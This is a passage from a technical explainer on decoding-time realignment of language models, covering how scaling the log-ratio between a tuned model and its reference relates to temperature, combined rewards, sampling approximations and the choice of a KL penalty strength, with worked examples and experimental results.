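Zhu and colleagues compare λ to sampling temperature, a setting in most decoding software that makes the next-token distribution sharper or flatter. The comparison is fair for someone adjusting the setting, but λ and temperature change the probabilities differently. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines it, a temperature t raises every probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results, so π becomes π<sup>1/t</sup>. λ turns π into π<sup>λ</sup> times π<sub>ref</sub><sup>1−λ</sup>. λ coincides with 1/t only when the reference model is uniform, because the second factor is then the same for every token and cancels in the rescaling.

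In the three-token example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the tuned probabilities and, after normalization, gives 0.11, 0.24 and 0.66, compared with 0.05, 0.18 and 0.77 at λ = 2. The two methods differ more when temperature is raised and λ is lowered. A very high temperature makes all three tokens about equally likely, while setting λ to zero restores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This makes the first token the most likely instead of the last, a change that adjusting the temperature can never produce.

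In *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026) explain the contrast by treating both as penalties. Temperature sampling maximises the average logit plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. As the weight on entropy grows, the solution approaches the uniform distribution, whereas with a growing KL penalty it approaches the reference model.

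They also note that the KL penalty does amount to a temperature when the scores to be maximised are the reference model's own logits. The tuned model would then be only a sharper copy of its reference, and λ would change only the sharpness. Even then, λ and 1/t would be different numbers. If tuning had squared the reference probabilities, λ = 2 would cube them, which corresponds to a temperature of ⅔ on the tuned model, not 1/λ = ½.

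In practice, people use λ and the sampling temperature t together. For example, the demonstration of DeRa on the chat model Zephyr-7b used a temperature of 0.7. If the temperature divides the combined logits, the exponents on the two models become (1 − λ)/t and λ/t, which sum to 1/t. When t is not 1, the resulting model is therefore generally not on the curve of optimal models. Comparisons between values of λ are easiest to interpret at a fixed temperature, preferably 1.

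### Several rewards

The same substitution works for a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose developers have tuned K models from one reference model, each for its own reward r<sub>i</sub> and all at penalty strength β, and want the optimum for λ<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>K</sub>r<sub>K</sub>. Each reward equals β times its model's log-ratio, plus a constant that cancels. The result is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1-(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_K)}\;\prod_{i=1}^{K}\pi^*_i(y|x)^{\lambda_i}$$

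where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". The reference model's exponent is one minus the sum of the weights. For single tokens, the combined logits are h<sub>ref</sub> plus the sum of λ<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>ref</sub>).

The three-token example can be extended with a second tuned model that has probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With both weights at 1, the reference model has an exponent of −1, and the result is 0.11, 0.45 and 0.45. Both rewards count in full, so the tokens that either model favoured gain probability. With both weights at ½, the reference model's exponent is zero and the result is a milder 0.26, 0.41 and 0.33.

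Shi and colleagues require the weights to sum to one, so the reference model drops out and need not run. With any other sum, it has to run too. At each step, their method takes the token with the largest product of weighted probabilities. Individual weights may be negative as long as the sum is one, which allows steering against a reward. Mitchell and colleagues' mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights w and 1 − w, has the same form when all the models are the same size.

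If the models were trained with different penalty strengths β<sub>i</sub>, each log-ratio represents a reward divided by a different β<sub>i</sub>. The optimum at a common strength β then requires an exponent of λ<sub>i</sub>β<sub>i</sub>/β for each model i, and one minus the sum of these exponents for the reference model.

### Conversions for later papers

Later papers use the same formula, but some change the zero point or the sign. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, keeps the same λ. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) adds α times the difference to the tuned model instead of the reference model. Since "after + α(after − before)" equals "before + (1 + α)(after − before)", its λ is 1 + α. ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, starts from the model before fine-tuning and moves away from the fine-tuned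 one, so a positive α reverses the tuning.

| Work | Combined scores | Model before tuning | Model after tuning | Scaling coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* | before + λ(after − before) | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ |
| Goodfire | after + α(after − before) | α = −1 | α = 0 | 1 + α |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | before + α(before − after) | α = 0 | α = −1 | −α |

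Goodfire's values of 0.3, 1 and 20 therefore correspond to λ = 1.3, 2 and 21, and the α of 4.5 in ALE's main example corresponds to λ = −4.5.

Even after conversion, coefficients are not fully comparable, because the same α shifts the logits by different amounts for different fine-tuned models. Reichherzer and colleagues point this out and use the KL divergence from the base model as a common measure. Goodfire's α of 20 gave coherent text only because the tuned model was early in its training and still differed little from the model before it. Goodfire recommends smaller values later in training, as the difference grows.

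Like proxy-tuning, *Logit Grafting* adds the difference between two small models' logits to a larger model's logits, with α as the coefficient. The result is again the optimum for a reward with a KL penalty, but the larger model is now the reference model. Setting α = 1 doesn't recover an already trained model, so α sets the strength of the reward taken from the small models and doesn't correspond to a point on the curve between them.

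### The cost of running two models

DeRa needs both models in memory and a forward pass through each for every token, so it doubles the memory and decoding time of ordinary sampling. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of one 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes, and those of two take up 28. For the Zephyr demonstration, the researchers loaded both models at four bits per parameter, which reduces the total to about 7 gigabytes. Each model also keeps its own cache of intermediate results, which grows with the length of the response. With K rewards, DeRa runs K tuned models, plus the reference model unless the weights given to the tuned models sum to one.

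Shi and colleagues save memory with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that turn one shared model into several tuned ones. This removes most of the duplicate weights but not the extra forward passes. They also spread the models over several machines. Each model computes its logits for the current token without using the other's, so the two passes can run in parallel given enough hardware.

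Combining the logits takes very little computation compared with the forward passes, so changing λ adds almost no work. Comparing six values of λ still takes six decoding runs, because the responses diverge as soon as one token differs. The method also needs the full set of logits from both models. Developers can get these from their own models, and anyone can get them from open-weight models, but a service that returns only text does not provide them.

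## Why sampling token by token is only an approximation

The result that λ = 2 halves the penalty strength assumes that whole responses are sampled and that the tuned model is exactly optimal. DeRa instead samples one token at a time, and its tuned model is not fully optimized. Either difference can make the realigned model deviate from the optimal model at penalty strength β/λ. A better sampler can remove the error from sampling token by token, but not the errors from training.

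### What the next-token formula leaves out

Under the exact formula, the probability of a next token v is the combined probability of all responses that continue with v, divided by that of all responses that begin with the text so far. Each response has a weight of π<sub>ref</sub><sup>1−λ</sup>π<sup>λ</sup>, which is a product over its tokens. We can therefore split it into a part for the text so far, a part for v and a part for the continuation z that follows v. The part for the text so far is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels and leaves

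$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(v|x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(v|x,y_{<t})^{1-\lambda}\;\pi(v|x,y_{<t})^{\lambda}\;F_\lambda(v)$$

$$F_\lambda(v) = \sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z|x,y_{<t},v)^{1-\lambda}\;\pi(z|x,y_{<t},v)^{\lambda}$$

DeRa uses the same expression without the factor F<sub>λ</sub>(v). Computing that factor would require summing over every possible continuation of every candidate token. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* therefore calls its next-token formula an approximation, as Mitchell and colleagues had done for emulated fine-tuning.

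The factor measures how much the two models disagree about what comes after v. The Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence with an adjustable order λ, is defined as

$$D_\lambda(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\lambda-1}\log\sum_z \pi(z)^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)^{1-\lambda}$$

so F<sub>λ</sub>(v) = exp((λ − 1)D<sub>λ</sub>), where D<sub>λ</sub> compares the two models' continuations after v. For positive λ the divergence is never negative, and it approaches the KL divergence as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0 and λ = 1 the factor is exactly 1, and DeRa returns the reference model and the tuned model without error. For interpolation, λ − 1 is negative and the factor is at most 1. For λ above 1 the factor is at least 1 and can grow without limit, and the same is true for λ below 0.

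The continuation sum affects next-token probabilities only if it differs between candidate tokens. If the models' predictions differ equally after every candidate, the sum cancels and the next-token formula is exact at that step. The formula is also exact for the last token of a response, because nothing follows it. In emulated fine-tuning with models of two sizes, however, the sum generally differs from 1 even when the log-ratio is unscaled, so the formula is already an approximation at a coefficient of one.

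### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens. Both models choose A or B as the first token, with probability 0.5 each. After A, the two models have the same probabilities for the second token. After B, the reference model chooses C with probability 0.9 and D with 0.1, while the tuned model chooses C with probability 0.1 and D with 0.9.

The two models give the first token the same probabilities, so its log-ratio is zero and DeRa picks A half the time at any λ. The exact probability also depends on the factor that follows each token. The factor after A is always 1, and the factor after B at λ = 2 is 0.1²/0.9 + 0.9²/0.1 = 8.11, so the exact probability of A is 1/(1 + 8.11) = 0.11.

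| λ | Factor after A | Factor after B | Probability of A in DeRa | Exact probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 8.11 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1 | 5,905 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |

The rewards explain why the exact answer changes with λ. Suppose β = 1 and the rewards equal the log-ratios, so the reward is 0 for any response starting with A, −2.2 for BC and 2.2 for BD. A model that must stay close to the reference model will usually follow B with C, the worst outcome, so at λ = 0.5 it does better to choose A more often. When the penalty for departing from the reference model is weak, the model can follow B with D almost every time, and B becomes the better choice. DeRa adjusts the second token's probabilities correctly, but doesn't account for that change when it chooses the first token.

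As a result, DeRa at λ = 2 departs less from the reference model in this example than its nominal penalty strength suggests. Its average reward is 1.10, compared with 1.95 for the exact optimum, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.14 nats instead of 2.39. Someone who used DeRa to predict the effect of halving the penalty would underestimate both the reward and the divergence.

The error in a real model depends on λ and the length of the remaining text. Near λ = 1, the logarithm of the factor is roughly λ − 1 times the KL divergence between the two models' continuations. If that divergence is 10 nats larger after one token than after another, raising λ from 1 to 1.1 should shift the log-odds between the two tokens by about 1, which DeRa omits. The factor compounds over longer continuations. In the previous section's three-token example, the weights summed to 1.63 at λ = 2 and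 0.93 at λ = 0.5. Ten such tokens in a row give a factor of about 130 at λ = 2 and about 0.5 at λ = 0.5. Interpolation is therefore generally safer, although a factor close to zero after one candidate token and close to 1 after another would still distort the choice between them.

### The same gap with a single model

Most of the experimental evidence on this gap comes from a simpler case with one model. If the reference model is uniform and all responses have the same length, the exact formula raises each response's probability to the power λ and rescales. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this the power distribution and write the exponent as α. Its token-by-token counterpart is sampling at temperature 1/α, and they describe treating the two as the same as a common misconception. To weight each possible next token, low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities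 of all continuations and then raises the sum to the power α, while the power distribution raises each continuation's probability to the power α and then adds.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a model asked for 2 + 2. The model starts by guessing with probability 0.6 and by planning with probability 0.4. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time, and guessing 55%. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling favours the more likely first step, so the model plans only 16.5% of the time. Under the power distribution, it plans 55% of the time, because planning followed by the right answer is the model's most likely response, with probability 0.38.

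Karan and Du wanted to improve reasoning. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give responses that were already likely. If so, sampling from the power distribution should achieve much the same without training. Their sampler uses the Metropolis–Hastings method. It picks a random position in the text, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how probable the old and new versions are. It builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten such attempts per block, and on average generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Across three models and three benchmarks of mathematics, programming and science, it scored 1.5 to 14.7 percentage points higher than low-temperature sampling.

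Ji, Tutunov and colleagues instead estimate the missing factor directly. They prove the single-model version of the decomposition above, then generate eight short continuations for each of the eight most likely next tokens and average the results. Because a ratio of noisy averages is biased, they add a correction; removing it lowered scores by 4.29% on average. In the slowest case for Metropolis–Hastings, their method cut the time per prompt from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes.

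### Carrying many responses at once

Another correction, sequential Monte Carlo, generates many candidate responses in parallel and gives each a weight that records how far the token-by-token sampler has departed from the exact distribution. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, it copies them and drops those with the least weight. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the power distribution with 64 candidates.

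They also prove that among samplers that do not look ahead, a temperature of 1/α is the best way to propose tokens, because the weight then does not depend on which token the sampler draws. The proof also works with π<sub>ref</sub><sup>1−λ</sup>π<sup>λ</sup> in place of a single model's power, so DeRa's formula is the best next-token rule that does not look ahead. Correcting it would require few changes, because at each step one would multiply a candidate's weight by the sum that DeRa already computes as its denominator.

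The table compares the methods on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, using the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and α = 4. The figures come from Azizi and colleagues, except the lookahead time, which is the range Ji, Tutunov and colleagues reported for their own set-up.

| Sampling method | Problems solved | Time, relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 1 |
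| Low temperature | 69.0% | 1 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 74.8% | 18.2 |
| Lookahead | 75.8% | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 76.1% | 1.46 |

The uncorrected method delivers about three quarters of the gain without extra computation, and the corrections add another six or seven points. The low time for sequential Monte Carlo somewhat understates the work involved, because the method still runs the model 64 times per token, but in a single batch that an otherwise idle graphics processor can absorb. A busy server would have less spare capacity, and using two models would double the work. Memory was less of a problem, since sharing stored results between candidates kept the increase to 2.9 gigabytes.

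When Azizi and colleagues weighted candidates without also copying and dropping them, accuracy fell by 3.6 points because a few candidates ended up with nearly all the weight. Raising α gradually over the first 100 tokens, instead of applying it in full from the start, improved accuracy by 2.2 points.

Results on other models are less uniform. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues found that with DeepSeek-Math-7B, low temperature scored 43.0% on science questions, against 36.4% for their own method. On the version of that model tuned by reinforcement learning, low temperature lowered the MATH500 score from 49.2% to 41.2%, while their method raised it slightly, to 50.2%. So token-by-token sharpening can substantially lower accuracy when whole-response sharpening does not, at least on a model that tuning has already sharpened.

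These experiments measure correct answers, not how closely a realigned model matches a retrained one, but they show that the omitted factor is large enough to affect results in responses of several hundred tokens. Work on combining several models is closer to DeRa. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) found that strings score significantly differently under token-level and whole-string normalisation. For combinations that favour agreement between models, sampling closer to the exact distribution also improved task performance. Interpolation favours agreement too, since a response's weight is low if either model gives it a very low probability, but extrapolation does not.

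### Sampling whole responses by Markov chain

The exact distribution is also familiar in the study of rare events. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) multiply a model's probability for each whole response by the exponential of a score, such as how hard the text is to read, and rescale. With the log-ratio as the score and λ as its multiplier, this would be exactly the whole-response formula. They sample with a Markov chain that repeatedly cuts a text at some point and regenerates the rest. The rescaling constant is unknown, so they run chains at several strengths and estimate all the constants together.

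The method targets the right distribution but needs a great many samples. Dorman and colleagues demonstrated it on a model with only eight million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, and warn that the computation can become prohibitive for large models. When *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applied the method to a set of rare events, one complete estimate required evaluating 128,000 texts. Even if each text counts as only half an ordinary response, because the chain regenerates only part of it, the method used 1.38 times as much computation as the paper's own method.

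Token-by-token scaling has one clear advantage. Reichherzer and colleagues point out that the exact probability of any sampled response under the scaled model can be computed from the same two forward passes that generated it, because each step has its own computable normaliser. The scaled model is well defined, but it differs from the one in the theorem.

### The missing term in image guidance

Classifier-free guidance, which Sanchez and colleagues adapted for text, is also only an approximation in its original setting, image diffusion models. These models start from random noise and remove a little at each step. Guidance amplifies the prompt's influence on each step by a factor w. This does not generally sample from the distribution in which the prompt's influence on the finished image is raised to the power w, though many users assume it does.

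*What does guidance do?* (2024) gives a simple counterexample. If every image clearly belongs to one class, the intended distribution is the same for every w, because raising a probability of 0 or 1 to a power doesn't change it. Yet stronger guidance pushes the samples towards the edge of the class and makes them less varied.

*Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues, 2025) identified the missing term as w − 1 times the gradient of a Rényi divergence between the model's distributions over finished images with and without the prompt. This is the counterpart of log F<sub>λ</sub>, with partly denoised images in place of partly written text. The term preserves variety by pushing samples towards regions where the two distributions differ most. It vanishes as the noise disappears, just as F<sub>λ</sub> becomes 1 at the last token.

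Their correction uses guidance only where the missing term is small. They first generate an image without guidance, then twice add a moderate amount of noise and remove it with guidance. With the same total number of steps, this lowered the Fréchet inception distance from 2.30 to 1.78 for a small model and from 1.81 to 1.48 for a large one. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. But a rival method that switches guidance off outside a middle range of noise levels scored 1.71 and 1.50, even though it is not designed to sample from the exact distribution. The gain may therefore come mostly from avoiding guidance at high noise.

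An image sampler can reduce this error by adding noise to a finished image and refining the whole image. A language model has to sample its first token before the rest of the text exists, so it can change that token only by going back and regenerating, as Metropolis–Hastings does.

### When the tuned model is not optimal

Even a perfect sampler would work from an imperfect log-ratio. Let e(x,y) be the difference between the log-ratio that training produced and the one that the optimal model would have. Multiplying by λ then gives

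$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big(r(x,y) + \beta\,e(x,y)\Big) - \lambda\log Z(x)$$

The exact whole-response formula would therefore return the optimum at β/λ for the reward r + βe, which includes the error as part of the reward. If tuning added 0.3 to the log-probability of some irrelevant phrase, the phrase would become about 1.35 times as likely at λ = 1, relative to text that tuning left alone, and about 20 times as likely at λ = 10. Since λ multiplies both the reward and the error, their ratio stays the same, but the error grows relative to the reference model's log-probabilities, which kept the text sensible. Noise in the log-ratios of rare tokens is one such error.

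Some of the error comes from unfinished training. Suppose training stopped when every log-ratio had reached half its optimal value. The tuned model would then be the optimum at 2β, and λ = 2 would give the optimum at β, although the developer would expect β/2. Real training is unlikely to bring every log-ratio to the same fraction of its optimal value, because a model may learn a change of tone long before it learns to avoid a rare mistake. In that case, no single λ can make up for the missing training.

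Reichherzer and colleagues observed the effect of training length directly by comparing six sets of fine-tuned weights for one model, three trained towards a secure way of writing code and three trained away from it. Moving the coefficient in the direction of insecure code raised the failure rate in every case, but later checkpoints reached the maximum in fewer steps. When they plotted the failure rate against KL divergence from the base model instead, the six curves roughly coincided over about four orders of magnitude. This supports their choice of KL divergence as the common measure, at least for short code snippets from a single base model.

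Other errors come from the limits of the data and the network. The theorem treats every prompt separately and allows any distribution over responses. But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one kind of prompt can change its answers to another.

Many fine-tuned models, including most that learned only from example answers, were trained without a KL penalty, so for them λ cannot refer to a penalty strength used in training. It can still weight the reward implied by the log-ratio, as in emulated fine-tuning, so λ = 2 doubles the weight of that reward relative to staying close to the reference model. Checking the result against a retrained model would require training on the implied reward, which includes every accidental effect of the original training.

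This also limits how much better samplers can help. As λ grows, the exact formula concentrates on the responses with the highest log-ratios, including any that are high by mistake. Because DeRa does not look ahead, it may sometimes avoid these responses, just as the model in the two-token example did not switch to B. When a realigned model differs from a retrained one, the sampler, the original training run and the retraining run may all have contributed, and comparing the two models is not enough to determine how much each did. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* therefore predicts that the task performance of realigned and retrained models will be strongly correlated but will not match perfectly.

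## Comparison with retrained models and the choice of a penalty strength

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), which proposed DeRa, tested that prediction by tuning small models at one penalty strength, tuning them again from scratch at several others, and comparing each retrained model with the realigned model at the same β/λ. These experiments are still the main evidence from language models that scaling the log-ratio can substitute for retraining. They also led to a way of choosing β with two training runs instead of one for every candidate value.

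### A reward for length

The first experiment used a reward computed exactly by a program. A summary of a news article earned 0 if it was 40 to 50 tokens long and −1 otherwise. The researchers fine-tuned T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, on example summaries and then tuned it by reinforcement learning at β = 0.1. The realigned and retrained models earned similar rewards, which rose as λ increased, and produced summaries with similar length distributions.

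This was a fairly easy test. A model can satisfy a length rule mostly through the probability of the end-of-text token, so it has little need to look ahead. The reward also has only two values, so a tuned model that had reached the optimum would have little left to gain from extrapolating above λ = 1. Suppose the reference model hits the target range 10% of the time. By the closed form, the optimal model hits it 23% of the time at β = 1, 94% at β = 0.2 and 99.96% at β = 0.1.

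The length reward is also easy to hack, since a model could copy the article and stop after 45 tokens. The researchers asked PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, to compare the summaries with those of the reference model. The win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins, fell for both realigned and retrained models as the length reward rose. Anyone who had chosen λ by the length reward would have picked a high value and got worse summaries.

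### Summaries of Reddit posts

The second experiment used the Reddit data that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The language model and the reward model were separate T5-Large models, each with about 770 million parameters, and the reward model was trained on human choices. The researchers tuned the language model at β = 0.1 with a policy-gradient method, a basic form of reinforcement learning, then set λ to 0.5, ⅔, 1, 2, 5 and 10. These values correspond to penalty strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01, and the researchers trained a separate model at each strength for comparison.

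Every model summarised 1,000 posts from the test set. PaLM 2 read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The researchers randomised the order of the summaries because a judge may favour the first one. They compared each realigned and retrained model with the reference model and with the tuned model at β = 0.1, and compared realigned models directly with retrained ones.

The win rates of realigned and retrained models agreed well, even at λ = 2, 5 and 10. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the experiment could have missed small differences. It was still precise enough for its purpose of finding out whether another penalty strength would beat 0.1. Weaker penalties appeared to do so in the realigned models, and tests on the retrained models confirmed it.

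The researchers repeated the experiment with DPO, also at β = 0.1. The win rates of realigned and retrained models were again correlated, but a λ below 1 gave better summaries.

### Why pairwise accuracy gave a different answer

The realigned and retrained policy-gradient models agreed less well on a second measure, pairwise accuracy. This is the share of summary pairs in the preference data for which a model gives the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. The models had similar accuracy at small λ, but the gap widened as λ grew. The researchers had expected this because they regard the token-by-token formula as a poor approximation above λ = 1, although the win rates had agreed at the same values of λ.

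Both results can be true because win rate depends on the text a model generates, whereas pairwise accuracy depends on the probabilities of fixed summaries that the model may never generate. Suppose two models each give the same good summary 90% of the time. For a pair in the test data, the first model assigns a probability of two in a million to the preferred summary and one in a million to the rejected one, and the second model does the reverse. A judge reading their output would see hardly any difference, but on this pair the first model scores 100% and the second 0%. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) raises the same objection to accuracy on fixed pairs in general, and notes that earlier experiments found little correlation between this accuracy and win rate.

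Sampling token by token also changes the probability of a given response. In the exact formula, all responses to a prompt share one rescaling constant, so it doesn't affect which of two responses is more likely. DeRa rescales at every token, by a constant that depends on the text so far. In the three-token example, the constant was 1.63 at λ = 2 and 19.84 at λ = 5, so each such token lowers the response's log-probability by 0.49 or 2.99, respectively. Rescaling has no effect at positions where the two models agree. Above λ = 1, DeRa therefore gives too little probability to responses with many positions where the models disagree, and the error grows with λ.

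Training could widen the gap further. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that, at the point in DPO training where held-out loss was lowest, the tuned model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Scaling can correct many more. Leaving aside the division by length, the exact formula sets the difference between two summaries' log-probabilities to the reference model's difference plus λ times the difference between their log-ratios. If the reference model favours the rejected summary by 5 and tuning moved the pair by 1 in the right direction, any λ above 5 reverses the ranking. A model retrained at β/λ might well still rank the pair wrongly, as most of the models that Chen and colleagues studied did.

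Chen and colleagues also tracked accuracy and win rate during DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The two rose together while the model was close to the reference model, but further away accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They suspect that continuing to widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses eventually damages what the model learned in pretraining. A large λ likewise moves a model far from the reference model, where accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to the quality of generated text.

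The win rate matters more than accuracy for choosing β, since users read what the model generates. But the accuracy results show that a realigned model at high λ is not a reliable substitute for a retrained one for tasks that use the probabilities themselves, such as ranking candidate responses.

### What the best λ reveals about the penalty

The Reddit experiments show how varying λ can help identify a badly chosen penalty strength, β. If quality peaks above λ = 1, the tuned model stayed too close to the reference model, so β was probably too high. A peak below λ = 1 suggests that β was too low. By this test, a β of 0.1 was too high for the policy-gradient method and too low for DPO, although both used the same dataset and type of model. A β that works for one training method may therefore be a poor choice for another. Even within one method, β is meaningful only relative to the scale of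 the reward.

A peak above λ = 1 can also mean that training stopped too early, as the previous section explained. Longer training might then work better than a weaker penalty. In the policy-gradient experiment, retraining showed that the weaker penalties did improve the summaries.

In practice, a developer can choose a penalty strength as follows:

1. Tune the model once at a plausible β.
2. Generate responses to a validation set at several values of λ on both sides of 1, with the same temperature throughout.
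3. Score the responses with a measure other than the training reward, and test skills that the reference model already had.
4. Choose the λ with the best scores. If the scores are level over some range, consider a small λ within it, which keeps more of the reference model.
5. Retrain at β/λ and evaluate the new model on the same tests.

Retraining at the end avoids running two models for every user, which is why *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) recommends it. At the 320 GPU-days that Stiennon and colleagues needed for one model, training at six values of β would take 1,920 GPU-days. Two runs would take 640, plus much less compute to generate and judge the responses. The saving disappears if the first sweep is misleading and the developer has to try several more values.

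### The case of Zephyr-7b

The most complete example of this procedure uses the chat model Zephyr-7b. Its developers had tuned it with DPO at β = 0.1 and released the weights from before and after tuning, so the DeRa researchers could begin the sweep without training any models.

They tried eleven values of λ, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions in eight subject areas for which GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. The score was close to its maximum at λ = 1, so a different penalty seemed unlikely to improve it much. But the score stayed nearly as high down to about λ = 0.5, which suggested that doubling the penalty would reduce chat quality only slightly.

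The researchers had reason to prefer the stronger penalty, because preference tuning tends to make models worse at mathematics and a model closer to the reference model should keep more of its ability. They therefore retrained Zephyr with a penalty strength of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original, a small loss that the sweep had predicted. They then ran all three trained models on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

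| Test | Before preference tuning | Original, β = 0.1 | Retrained, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 57.42 | 62.03 | 61.77 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 82.23 | 84.36 | 84.04 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 61.42 | 61.07 | 61.79 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 43.58 | 57.45 | 54.72 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 77.58 | 77.74 | 76.95 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 36.47 | 12.74 | 30.02 |
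| Average | 59.78 | 59.23 | 61.55 |

The original tuning had cut the GSM8K score by almost two thirds. The stronger penalty recovered about 73% of that loss and kept about 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA. The average over all six tests rose by 2.32 points, but only because of GSM8K, since the average of the other five fell from 68.5 to 67.9. Whether the retrained model is better overall therefore depends on how much its users care about mathematics.

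MT-Bench scores alone gave no reason to change the penalty, because they were best near the original setting. The researchers chose λ = 0.5 because they suspected a loss that MT-Bench did not show. They reported GSM8K scores only for the three trained models, so it is unknown whether a realigned model's score at λ = 0.5 would have predicted the recovery. Running GSM8K during the sweep, before retraining, would have taken little compute and provided the missing score.

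### What a sweep can miss

A sweep can only find problems that the validation measure detects. If the judge of the summaries scores confident wording as highly as the reward model does, both scores will keep rising while the summaries become less accurate. Retraining would not expose the mistake, since the same judge would also score the retrained model highly. Human ratings on a sample of responses and separate tests of accuracy give some protection. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), which proposes another preference-tuning method, recommends stronger regularisation when developers have little confidence in the data or the reward model. For a flat curve like Zephyr's, that advice supports choosing the smaller λ.

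β is also only one of many settings that determine the result. λ gives no information about what a different learning rate, dataset or reward model would have done. Even the way that a program estimates the KL divergence matters. Computing it exactly would require probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, so most training programs estimate it from the tokens they happen to sample. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several such estimates while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, all at β = 0.1. Performance differed between them, and estimates that gave a correct gradient on average did better than the usual one, on mathematics and on other tasks.

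John Schulman described that usual estimate in 2020, and GRPO later adopted it. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, explain that the estimate has the right average value, but that its gradient belongs to the KL divergence with the two models exchanged. This matters for realignment because the formula for λ depends on the direction of the divergence. With the exchanged divergence, the optimal model is

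$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{c(x) - r(x,y)}$$

where the constant c(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The log-ratio is then no longer the reward divided by β plus a constant, so doubling it does not give the optimum at β/2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, describes a correction that removes the bias in the gradient. For a model trained with the older estimate, λ still adjusts how strongly the tuning shows, but the conversion to a penalty strength is unreliable.

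The comparisons are also limited by model size. Those at several penalty strengths used models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the one at seven billion parameters used a single retrained model. As of late 2026, there appears to have been no comparable test on larger language models. The nearest replication is *DeRaDiff*, which compared realigned image generators with ones trained at several other penalty strengths.

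### KL penalties in reasoning training, 2025 and 2026

A sweep over β matters less if developers don't use a KL penalty. In training for mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a program that checks the final answer and returns 1 or 0. Penalties in this kind of training are much weaker than Zephyr's. DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001, according to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *Euston* (2026) used the same value to train an eight-billion-parameter model to label mathematical statements as true or false, and describes this value as low enough to let the model move far from its reference.

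Other developers leave the penalty out. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, has none, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows it by setting β to zero. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual argument is that a penalty hinders models from learning long chains of reasoning. A program that checks answers is also harder to exploit than a learned reward model, which weakens the original case for the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty because the two graphics processors used for training did not have enough memory to hold the reference model beside the one being trained.

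*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. If that holds for other models, a single β is always a compromise between domains, and a sweep of λ on each domain would show how much performance each domain loses.

In several experiments, training went wrong without a penalty. Zhang and Ba needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own confidence instead of for correct answers, which tends to make responses shorter and shorter. A β of 0.005 moderately slowed this collapse but did not prevent it. Developers also use KL terms to preserve earlier skills. When *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning*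 (2026) removed one of the two terms in its penalty, the model forgot much of its mathematics while learning new tasks.

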